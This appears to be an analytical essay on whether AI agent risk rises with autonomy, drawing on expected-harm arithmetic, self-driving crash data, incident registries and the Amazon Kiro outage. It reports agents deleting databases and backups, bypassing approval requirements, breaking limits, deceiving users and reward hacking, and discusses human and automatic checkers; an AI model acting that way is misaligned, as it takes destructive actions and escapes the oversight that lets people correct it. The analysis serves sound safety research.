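Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk increases with each level of autonomy, but they don't say how fast. The shape of the increase matters to anyone deciding where to put checks. If risk rises in a straight line, each extra stretch of unsupervised work adds the same amount. If it jumps at one point, a single check there could prevent most of the harm. And if it peaks at partial autonomy, a company that removes some of its supervision could end up worse off than one that removes all of it or none.

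The answer depends partly on how risk is measured. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, and nobody checks its work until the end.

| Steps before a person checks | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% |

The average number of errors rises in a straight line, but the chance of at least one error rises quickly and then flattens because it can't exceed 100%. The average is the better guide to harm if every error costs about the same, as wrong refunds might. If the first error does nearly all the damage, the chance of at least one is the better guide. For example, once an agent has leaked the shop's customer database, leaking it again adds little harm.

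The shape of the curve also depends on how autonomy is measured. One can count the steps between human checks, but most scales, including Mitchell and colleagues' five levels, only rank systems from less to more autonomous. They don't define the distance between levels, so spacing the levels differently can turn a rising curve into a straight line. Changing the spacing can't remove a peak, however, and a peak would contradict the claim that risk increases with each level.

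### A worked example of expected harm

The table below uses invented figures to calculate expected harm as the product of its four factors. One unit of severity is the harm done by a typical uncaught mistake in the first arrangement.

| Arrangement | Actions | Harmful | Not caught | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the work | 10 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.01 |
| The agent works alone | 100 | 1% | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |
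| Alone, with a checker that catches 95% | 100 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Alone, with a checker that catches 99.9% | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 |

When the agent works alone, it takes ten times as many actions but causes 350 times as much expected harm. The extra actions account for a factor of ten, the lower catch rate for a factor of seven, and the greater severity for a factor of five. If severity rose because someone had connected the agent to the payment service, the factor of five is due to access rather than autonomy. With severity held at 1, the increase is 70-fold in total and sevenfold per action.

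The last two rows add an automatic checker and change nothing else. With a checker that catches 95% of harmful actions, expected harm is 25 times as high as under supervision, even though the person caught only 90%. At 99.9%, expected harm is half the supervised figure, so risk has fallen as autonomy has risen. The checker must catch 99.8% just to match the supervised figure, because there are more actions and the harm is more severe.

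This standard is demanding partly because the two arrangements do different amounts of work. To get as much done under supervision, the person would have to check ten batches of ten actions, with a total expected harm of 0.1. The checker would then have to catch 98% of errors to match that level of harm. If severity also stayed at 1, any checker that caught more errors than the person would reduce the harm.

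People may also catch far less than 90%. In Anthropic's test of human reviewers, people caught 13.6% and the checker caught 89%. At those rates, expected harm per action would fall by about a third, even after the fivefold rise in severity.

### Proportional and steeper increases

Harm rises in proportion to autonomy when only the number of actions changes. If the programmer's agent handles 100 refunds between checks instead of ten, and the other factors stay the same, it does ten times as much work and causes ten times as much harm. A proportional increase is therefore a weak argument against autonomy, because the benefits may grow just as fast.

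Some security results fit this pattern. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successful prompt injections rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Ten times as many attacks on an agent should therefore lead to about ten times as many successful ones, as long as the mix of attacks stays the same.

Risk rises more steeply when several factors grow together. If more autonomy doubles the number of actions, the share of harmful actions that get through, and the severity of those actions, expected harm rises eightfold. But the share that gets through can't exceed 100%, so once it reaches 70%, it can grow by less than half again. After it reaches 100%, harm can grow faster than the number of actions only if a larger share of actions are harmful or the harmful ones become more severe.

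In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents lost control in 55% of runs when restrictions were missing and a forbidden action was available. This supports the idea that risk factors multiply, but it doesn't show that autonomy increases those factors.

Onweller and colleagues came closer to measuring how risk changes with autonomy, because they changed only the limit on tool calls in their tests of research agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of unsupported claims rose until the limit reached 50 calls and then almost levelled off. For GPT-5.4, it jumped early, levelled off, and jumped again at the highest limit. Neither rise was a straight line. These figures are shares of claims, so the total number of unsupported claims could follow a different curve if longer searches produce longer reports.

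### A jump at the first irreversible action

Suppose the programmer's agent first reads complaints, then drafts refunds, and finally sends them. A wrong draft does almost no harm if somebody reads it, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Expected harm could therefore stay low through the first two stages and jump at the third.

Bilal and colleagues order agents for computer networks and cloud services in a similar way. Read-only assistants are at the bottom, followed by systems that recommend what to investigate, systems that draft configuration changes, and finally controllers that keep making changes and checking the results. Bilal and colleagues also separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. A check between the two is useful because the agent can do all the preparation alone and stop only before making the change.

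They also say that step is different because an agent that both interprets a situation and acts on it can directly take a service offline if it misreads a dashboard or an ambiguous manual. Even a correct new configuration can cause disruption while the system switches to it.

However, their review of 185 sources does not measure a jump in harm. They found limited evidence on agents that make changes, which is a good reason for caution but is compatible with a large jump, a small one or none.

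Risk can also jump before the first irreversible change. Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak private data while only answering a question, so a check on changes to files would have missed the problem. An agent crosses the threshold for data theft when it first gains a way to send information out. It may cross the threshold for false information when it first publishes something that nobody has read. An agent that handles refunds, reads private files and posts online could cross three thresholds at different times.

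Such thresholds depend on access as much as on autonomy. An agent that can't send payments can't make a wrong one, however long it works unsupervised. If it can send payments but each one needs effective approval, the jump in risk is smaller. The jump is largest when the agent gains the ability to pay and loses the check on payments at the same time.

### Is partial autonomy the most dangerous?

Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits than fully autonomous ones, depending on the task and on how people are involved. The opposite could be true if partial autonomy makes people inattentive while leaving them responsible for catching mistakes.

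Suppose one of 100 actions is harmful, with a severity of 1. A person who does the work by hand catches 90% of her own mistakes, a bored supervisor catches 30% of an agent's, and an automatic checker catches 95% of an unsupervised agent's. As autonomy increases, expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and then falls to 0.05.

Driving offers the best data on this possibility. The engineering body SAE International grades automated driving by levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human supervision under certain conditions, such as in one part of a city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous and that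 many drivers trust the technology too much.

#### Partly automated cars

Insurers' research has not found that partly automated cars crash more often. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding partial automation did not reduce these claims further. On BMWs, partial automation also had no significant benefit beyond that of the features that usually came with it.

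Insurance claims include many minor collisions on roads where drivers seldom use partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 US states, focusing on highways and on the kinds of crash the technology might prevent. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, Rogues with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer.

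The extra reduction probably came from something about the cars or their owners other than partial automation, because Cicchino found a similar advantage on slower roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

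That is different from finding that it causes them. She also could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed, so harm during use could be hidden among the many miles people drove without it. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform differently.

More recent evidence mostly concerns drivers' attention. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS says the institute still sees no benefit from combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, and that drivers are more likely to do other things while using them. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). These findings support the proposed cause of a peak in risk, but they can't establish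 the peak itself, because crash investigations don't count the crashes that a system prevented.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, has also become more positive about partial automation. In 2024 he compared it to power windows, but in July 2026 he told WTOP News that such systems can have a safety benefit (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). He still worried that they would encourage distraction.

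#### Driverless cars

Results for Level 4 cars are much more favourable, at least for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives detailed figures for 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo published the research and says in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it after peer review. A more recent Waymo analysis covers over 220 million miles.

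The human benchmark estimates how often people would crash if they drove in the same places, on the same days and at the same hours as Waymo's cars. It combines 2023 crash records and mileage from the same counties with detailed traffic-volume data. Adjusting for place and time matters because Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do, and human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are roughly two to six times the average.

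Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

The adjustment for place and time multiplied the human crash rate by 1.41 to 1.71. Without it, the 82% reduction would still have been roughly 70% or more, so the finding of a large reduction does not depend on the adjustment. The reduction has also changed little as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes.

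*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, checks Waymo's safety from outside the company. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps in driverless cars, while people often don't report crashes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Counting only crashes that met that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years.

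That figure is based on 64 crashes. At the human rate, there would have been about 200, so wrongly excluded crashes could explain the whole difference only if the researchers had left out about 136 driverless Waymo crashes. The benchmark did not account for time of day, which probably works against Waymo. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

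| Research | Who did it | Driverless miles | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo | 127 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |

The two studies are not fully independent, because both use mileage that Waymo supplied and crash reports that companies filed with the federal government. Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Newer vehicles alone therefore don't explain the difference.

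The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is therefore fairly strong for the places where they operate. It is much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. Cruise, a rival that shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 50 crashes that IIHS considered reportable, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

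#### What the driving data say about a peak

Partial automation adds no clear benefit or harm beyond other safety features, while Waymo's driverless cars crash far less than human drivers do. These results suggest that crash risk stays roughly flat and then falls as autonomy increases. This contradicts the idea that more autonomy always means more risk, but it doesn't confirm that risk peaks at Level 2.

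The results also can't be joined into a single curve. Cicchino's main comparison covered highways, while the driverless cars in the IIHS study stayed off them. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors that ordinary Level 2 cars lack. A company may also remove the driver only where its system already performs well, in which case good performance leads to autonomy rather than resulting from it.

A better test would compare crash rates for the same Waymo cars with and without a human supervisor. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened in supervised operation. IIHS could not compare the two rates because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation. Even with the supervised mileage, the comparison could mislead if Waymo used supervisors mainly in unfamiliar areas or to test new software.

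### Why agents may differ from cars

A driverless car does one kind of job in a limited area. SAE's Level 5 is for vehicles that can drive anywhere under all conditions, and IIHS notes that none exists. An agent that takes on any computer task is closer to Level 5 than to a Waymo taxi in Phoenix. The driving results are more relevant to an agent that only processes refunds under $50 with a fixed set of tools.

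Crashes are also easier to count than an agent's mistakes. A collision usually leaves damage, and US regulators require companies to report it. If an agent puts a wrong figure in a report or sends private data to a stranger, it may be months before anyone notices. Without a reliable count of failures, a company could remove supervision too early and see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Agents also face people who try to make them fail. A crash rate measured over millions of miles is a reasonable guide to next month's rate if traffic stays much the same, but an agent's failure rate can change suddenly when an attacker discovers a working prompt injection.

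The problem of inattentive supervisors applies better to agents. Both a Level 2 driver and a programmer answering approval prompts watch a system that is usually right, and both may stop paying attention. But the programmer can often take several minutes to decide, while the driver may have only a second or two. Good design could therefore do more to prevent a peak in risk for agents than for cars.

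### Average harm and extreme harm

Two agents can have the same expected harm and pose very different dangers. Suppose one loses $100 on one job in a hundred, while the other loses $1 million on one job in a million. Both lose an average of $1 per job. A small shop could treat the first agent's losses as a routine expense, but a single failure by the second could bankrupt it. More autonomy could reduce the average loss by preventing many small mistakes and still make a disaster more likely.

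Disasters are difficult to measure because they are rare. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 220 million miles, yet the company acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too infrequent for a direct comparison with human drivers. Agents have no comparable record. If an agent completed 10,000 jobs without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000. If each disaster cost $1 million, that rate would add $300 to the average cost of a job, which could exceed the cost of all the small errors observed.

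#### Speed and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run it. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack, so a fault can spread before anyone intervenes.

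An approval prompt loosens the coupling between an agent's steps because the agent has to wait. Switching off the prompts tightens the coupling, and connecting the agent to other agents that act on its output tightens it further. An automatic delay, such as holding every refund for an hour, would also leave time to stop a fault from spreading.

Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining how a small fault can become a large loss than for estimating the risk of a particular agent, because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. He placed aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airline travel has become far safer since he wrote.

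The trading firm Knight Capital suffered such a loss on 1 August 2012. Its software was not an AI agent in the modern sense, but it sent orders to the stock market without a person approving each one. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an old function started up and kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

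That is an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to around $50 million. The harm from a fast system depends heavily on how long people take to understand and stop a failure, so a fault that would be trivial at one trade an hour can destroy a company at thousands of trades a minute.

Knight's staff were present throughout. They had received automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When they tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The ability to intervene gave Knight little protection because its staff did not understand the failure in time. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the trading without anyone diagnosing the cause.

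#### Many copies of one model

Failures can also become extreme when many happen at once. Suppose 1,000 shops use copies of the same agent, and each copy sends one wrong refund on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten shops are affected on a typical day, and a day with 100 wrong refunds almost never happens. If the failures all have the same cause, such as a faulty model update, all 1,000 shops are affected on one day in 100 and none on the other 99.

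The average is ten wrong refunds a day in both cases, but the harm may differ. Suppose the shops share a payment company that can reverse 100 wrong refunds a day before the money leaves. If the failures are independent, it reverses almost all of them. If they share a cause, it reverses 100 on the bad day and 900 get through, an average of nine a day. Failures that happen together can therefore increase expected harm as well as worst-case harm, because there are too many to correct at once.

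The shared model causes this problem, and autonomy can make it worse. If a programmer at each shop reviewed the refunds, some would probably notice the fault early and warn the others. Removing all 1,000 reviewers removes that chance. An automatic checker might not make up for the loss if every shop uses the same one, because it would miss the same faults at all of them.

Companies can limit these losses without reviewing every action. Bilal and colleagues include "execution budgets" among the safeguards they propose for each level of autonomy. If the shop's payment service caps refunds at $5,000 a day, a runaway agent can't lose more than that through refunds before the next morning. But if the same failure struck all 1,000 shops at once, they could lose $5 million in a day, and each would see only its own $5,000 loss. The payment company or the model's supplier would be better placed to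 recognise the pattern and stop the agents everywhere.

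## How can the effect of autonomy be told apart from capability and access?

In public records of AI failures, harm is more common when the system was more autonomous. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues published figures on 336 records from their Agent Incident Registry in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Someone suffered harm in 8% of the records about assistants, 8% of those about systems that needed approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. However, the registry contains only disclosed cases, and in 242 of the 336 a researcher or vendor was reporting a weakness, usually before it had hurt anyone. The percentages are therefore not failure rates, and they don't show that full autonomy makes an agent more than six times as dangerous as an assistant.

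### How cases reach the registry

Kumar and colleagues sort their records into four categories by how each case came to light. The table combines these into field cases (attacks seen in real use and failures that happened without an attacker) and disclosures (weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated).

| Autonomy | Field cases with harm | Disclosures with harm | Field cases as a share of all records | All records with harm |
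|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval needed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 56% | 54% |

The last two columns are almost the same. Field cases nearly always involve harm and disclosures almost never do, so the share of records with harm mostly reflects how many field cases each group contains. Among field cases alone, harm does not rise steadily with autonomy. The overall share with harm also depends on who publishes. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving harm, and excluding it raises the share from 24% to 31%.

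Kumar and colleagues also reweighted their full catalogue of 487 records to give every autonomy group the same mix of disclosure categories, keeping the harmful share within each category unchanged. The overall harmful share was then 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that needed approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so most of the gap disappeared. The 41% is based on only three field cases, all harmful. If one of the two that involved no attacker had ended without harm, the figure would have been about 32%.

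Autonomy may still have an effect. How a case comes to light depends partly on whether it did harm, since people report a deleted database but usually not a harmless slip. Reweighting by disclosure category can therefore remove a real effect along with the distortion. The invented figures below show two situations, each with equal numbers of supervised and autonomous agents in use.

| Situation | Agents | Harmful field cases | Harmless field cases | Disclosures | Share with harm |
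|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy raises harm tenfold | Supervised | 10 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| | Autonomous | 100 | 10 | 100 | 48% |
| Autonomy has no effect | Supervised | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% |
| | Autonomous | 100 | 10 | 100 | 48% |

In the second situation, researchers have simply published ten times as many demonstrations about supervised systems. Both situations produce the same two percentages, which are close to the registry's own. In both, 91% of field cases are harmful at either level of autonomy, so reweighting nearly eliminates the gap whether or not autonomy is dangerous. Telling the situations apart would require knowing how many agents of each kind were running and how often they did harm, which the registry does not record.

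The registry can't separate autonomy from access either, because all 487 records list the agent's access to tools as "unknown". Its autonomy labels also describe what the system did during the event, not how the product was normally set up. An agent that skipped its approval prompt and then deleted a database would probably count as semi-autonomous, so the approval group may be missing the cases in which approval failed. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest, because their employer sells agent-security products, but they say that the pattern does not identify an effect of autonomy.

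### The same failures in different forms

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how failures change with autonomy, not how common they are. They classed 453 of their 695 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Twelve types of failure occurred at both levels, but they often took different forms at each.

| Type of failure | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
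|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the request | An image tool asked for a more professional headshot lightened an Asian student's skin | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
| Error goes unnoticed | A consultancy's report to the Australian government cited invented research | A coding agent's faulty access check went live in more than 170 applications |
| No time to intervene | A phone notification named the winner of a darts final that had not been played | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
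| No effective repair | A chatbot's false accusations against a journalist came back three days after their removal | An agent took a stranger off a gym's waiting list and could not restore the place |

The low-autonomy examples are mostly wrong outputs, which someone can in principle correct, while the high-autonomy ones are mostly actions, whose effects are harder to contain or undo. This fits the idea that autonomy changes how severe a failure can be. But the difference also depends heavily on access, since an agent without a payment card could not have bought the eggs.

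High-autonomy cases made up only 35% of the incidents in the study, but 54 of the 60 in which nobody had time to intervene. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about risk from such differences, because their sources are public reports, which tend to cover severe outcomes and consumer products. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing the two autonomy levels partly means comparing old systems with new, more capable ones.

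They are less careful in discussing the implications, where they write that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails rather than whether it fails. Finding all 12 types at both levels of autonomy doesn't support this, because one level could still produce them a hundred times as often as the other. The finding also depends partly on how they built the categories. As they acknowledge, they developed the 12 types from a collection in which most incidents were low-autonomy, and a different collection might have led to different types.

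### Why 300 reports are not a rate

The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, counts cases in which AI systems appear to deceive people or work against their instructions. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Commentators linked the rise to growing autonomy. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), for instance, said it raised "fresh concerns about the risks of increasingly autonomous technology".

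*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method. Software collects posts on X that mention AI, contain words suggesting deception or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat. One language model discards clearly irrelevant posts, and another scores the rest from 0 to 9 on how strongly they suggest that a system covertly pursued a goal its user did not want, or did something similar. Posts that score at least 5 count as incidents once duplicates have been merged. Between October 2025 and March 2026, this reduced about 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a small change in how convincing people's posts were could change the total a lot.

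Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that people were not merely talking about the subject more, but it doesn't account for how much they used AI agents. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, 15 million tasks a month would produce 150 incidents and 30 million would produce 300, even though no single task had become more dangerous. If tasks had risen to 60 million, 300 incidents would mean that the rate per task had halved.

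The July figure is also less unusual than it seems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, July's total was close to what the Observatory had already recorded in the spring. In that case, the count must have fallen by about half before June and then risen again. Autonomy is unlikely to have fallen and recovered within a few months, so it does not easily explain this swing. A change in what people noticed and posted is at least as plausible an explanation, especially since the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July.

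The Observatory says its figures probably understate the problem, since an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it and posts about it. This is probably true, but a constant undercount would not produce a rise. The figures could rise because people report a larger share of incidents, and nobody has measured whether that share has changed. Most of this year's reports came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye. The method also covers ordinary chatbot conversations, so it doesn't isolate failures by autonomous agents.

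A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, has the same limitation. It lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, which it describes as reports, not verified events. A model rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them. Both collections are good evidence that agents ignore instructions in ordinary use as well as in laboratories, but neither can show how often this happens.

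### Rival explanations

Even a complete count of harm, with the number of tasks to divide it by, would not isolate the effect of autonomy. Agents that work alone differ from supervised ones in several other ways:

- They tend to run on more capable models, because companies let a system work alone once it performs well. If better models make fewer mistakes, this makes autonomy look safer than it is. If they carry out harmful actions more competently, it makes autonomy look more dangerous.
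- They tend to have more access, for example to stored passwords.
- They tend to get longer and harder tasks, since there is little point in delegating a job that takes a minute.
- They tend to have more experienced users, as Anthropic's usage data suggest.
- Their failures attract more attention. A journalist is more likely to write about an agent that deletes a database than about an engineer who does the same.

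Task difficulty alone could have a very large effect. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, estimated from developers' published figures that agents coordinated with one another outside their limits about 47 times as often on tasks that were never solved as on tasks that were. Some of that difference may arise because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying for longer and so have more chances to break a rule.

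Differences in access can make autonomy appear to increase harm when it has no effect. Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of jobs in a sealed environment and 10% of jobs on live systems, whether or not anyone supervises it. A company runs 1,000 supervised jobs, of which 900 are sealed, and 1,000 unsupervised jobs, of which 900 are live. The supervised jobs cause harm 19 times and the unsupervised ones 91 times. The unsupervised rate is nearly five times as high only because more of those jobs run on live systems.

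If the company had recorded which jobs were live, it could compare live jobs only with other live jobs, and the apparent effect of autonomy would vanish. This statistical adjustment works only for recorded differences. Incident reports seldom include the model's capability, the agent's permissions and the difficulty of its task, and they often leave unclear which of these mattered.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

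The dispute over the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, involving the coding agent Kiro, shows how hard it can be to separate autonomy from access even in a single case. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Stack repeats the newspaper's quotation from an unnamed senior Amazon employee: "The engineers let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention."

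Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the interruption as brief and limited to one service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. According to Gizmodo, the company called the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an AI agent did.

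On the newspaper's account, the outage required both broad permissions and a lack of human review, whereas Amazon's distinction rests on the assumption that only one of them was the cause. Without permission to delete the environment, the agent could have worked unsupervised without causing this damage. An attentive engineer who saw the deletion command before it ran could also have refused it, despite the agent's broad permissions. Because fixing either problem would have prevented the outage, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

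Amazon's other statements don't rule out a role for autonomy. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. If so, someone must have either turned off the authorisation requests for the relevant actions or approved them. Turning them off would have been a choice to give Kiro more autonomy, while approving them would be another case of approval failing to stop a harmful action.

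Amazon's response to the outage also changed autonomy and access together. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems, which limits what an agent can reach by adding a human check. Wang and colleagues say that Kiro bypassed an existing requirement for two people to approve changes, but The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that peer review became mandatory only after the outage. AWS may normally have required a second person's approval but exempted the engineer's role.

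Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. But even a full and agreed account of the outage would not show whether autonomy raised the risk. Amazon may be right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but we would need to compare how often engineers do so when fixing a similar problem with how often an unsupervised agent does.

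### Separating attempts from opportunities

Bouke offers a way to divide up such failures. The chance that an agent breaks a limit on any one attempt at its task is the product of two others:

chance of breaking a limit = chance that the agent tries × chance that its environment lets it succeed

The second factor depends mainly on access and other safeguards, while the first depends more on the agent. The two are not fully independent, because an agent may try different things when it finds different tools or has already been blocked.

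In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke examined, the environment allowed the forbidden action to take effect. But forbidden actions that a safeguard blocks are much less likely to be reported, so this doesn't show that weak environments are usually to blame.

Autonomy enters through the number of attempts an agent makes before a person checks on it. Bouke assumes that a run can also end in better ways, for instance if the agent finishes the task properly or stops and asks for help. If all these chances stay constant from one attempt to the next, then:

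chance of breaking a limit within *K* attempts = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)*ᴷ*]

Here *e* is the chance of breaking a limit on each attempt, and *h* is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of finishing properly on each attempt. It tries something forbidden on 2% of attempts, and its environment lets half of those succeed, so *e* is 1% and *h* is 4% + 1% = 5%.

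| Agent and environment | Check after 10 attempts | Check after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8% | 18% |
| Environment lets a quarter of forbidden tries succeed | 4% | 10% |
| Agent is twice as likely to finish properly | 7% | 11% |

Longer gaps between checks raise the risk in every row, but how much depends on access and capability. If a test reports only that an agent broke a limit in about 10% of runs, readers can't tell whether people seldom checked the agent in a well-guarded environment or often checked it in a poorly guarded one.

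Most published tests have this problem. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that none reported everything needed to estimate the separate chances. Only 20 recorded both broken rules and safe stops as outcomes. Seventy-nine counted an agent as having failed if it ran out of attempts, so their results did not show whether it would have gone on to finish, ask for help or break a rule.

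### The decisive test

Wang and colleagues propose that an evaluation should keep the model and task fixed, vary how people supervise the agent, and ask whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. To measure the effect of autonomy on risk, an experimenter would also have to assign the supervision at random and measure the harm. For the online shop, the experiment could work like this:

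1. The experimenter builds a replica of the shop's systems, with invented customers and a simulated payment service, and prepares a large set of refund jobs of varying difficulty.
2. Copies of one model do the jobs with the same instructions, tools, permissions and automatic safeguards.
3. A random draw decides whether a person checks each run after every action, after every ten, after every hundred or only at the end.
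4. Other people do a random sample of the same jobs without an agent.
5. Assessors who don't know how anyone supervised a run add up the cost of the damage, using a price list fixed in advance.

With random assignment, hard jobs would be about equally common in every group, so they could not explain a difference between groups. The same applies to the other rival explanations, including factors nobody had thought to record.

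Experimenters should measure the average harm per completed job, because agents that wait for approval do less work. Suppose in one week, agents with frequent checks complete 50 jobs and do $100 of damage, while agents working alone complete 200 and do $300. The second group does more damage in total but less per job, at $1.50 compared with $2. The damage total should include jobs the agent abandoned, or an agent could improve its score by giving up after doing harm.

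The result depends on the reviewers as much as on the schedule of checks. If they approve everything, frequent checks will appear useless, even though better reviewers might have made them valuable. The experimenter should therefore report what share of harmful actions the reviewers stopped. An extra group could receive sham checks, in which the agent pauses but software always approves the action. If real checks worked no better than sham ones, any benefit would come from the pause rather than the reviewers' judgement.

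To compare the effects of autonomy and access, the experimenter would run every schedule with narrow permissions and again with broad ones. The table shows four possible patterns of results, with invented figures for average harm per completed job.

| Pattern | Narrow access, frequent checks | Narrow access, rare checks | Broad access, frequent checks | Broad access, rare checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
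| Autonomy raises risk | $1 | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| Access matters more | $1 | $1.10 | $10 | $11 |
| Autonomy is dangerous only with broad access | $1 | $1 | $1 | $10 |
| Autonomy does not raise risk | $2 | $1 | $4 | $2 |

The first pattern would support the claim that autonomy itself is dangerous, since harm is five times as high with rare checks at either level of access. Under the second, a company would gain far more by cutting permissions than by adding reviewers. The third is what we would expect if the newspaper's account of the Kiro outage is right. A general statement about the risk of autonomy would then be misleading, because the risk would depend on what the agent could reach. The last pattern would undermine the claim that autonomy itself is dangerous, at least for this kind of job.

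Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model would show how much capability matters. If the stronger model with rare checks did less harm than the weaker one with frequent checks, a better model would protect the shop more than closer supervision. The difference in harm between rare and frequent checks might also shrink as models improve, in which case autonomy would add less risk later than it does now.

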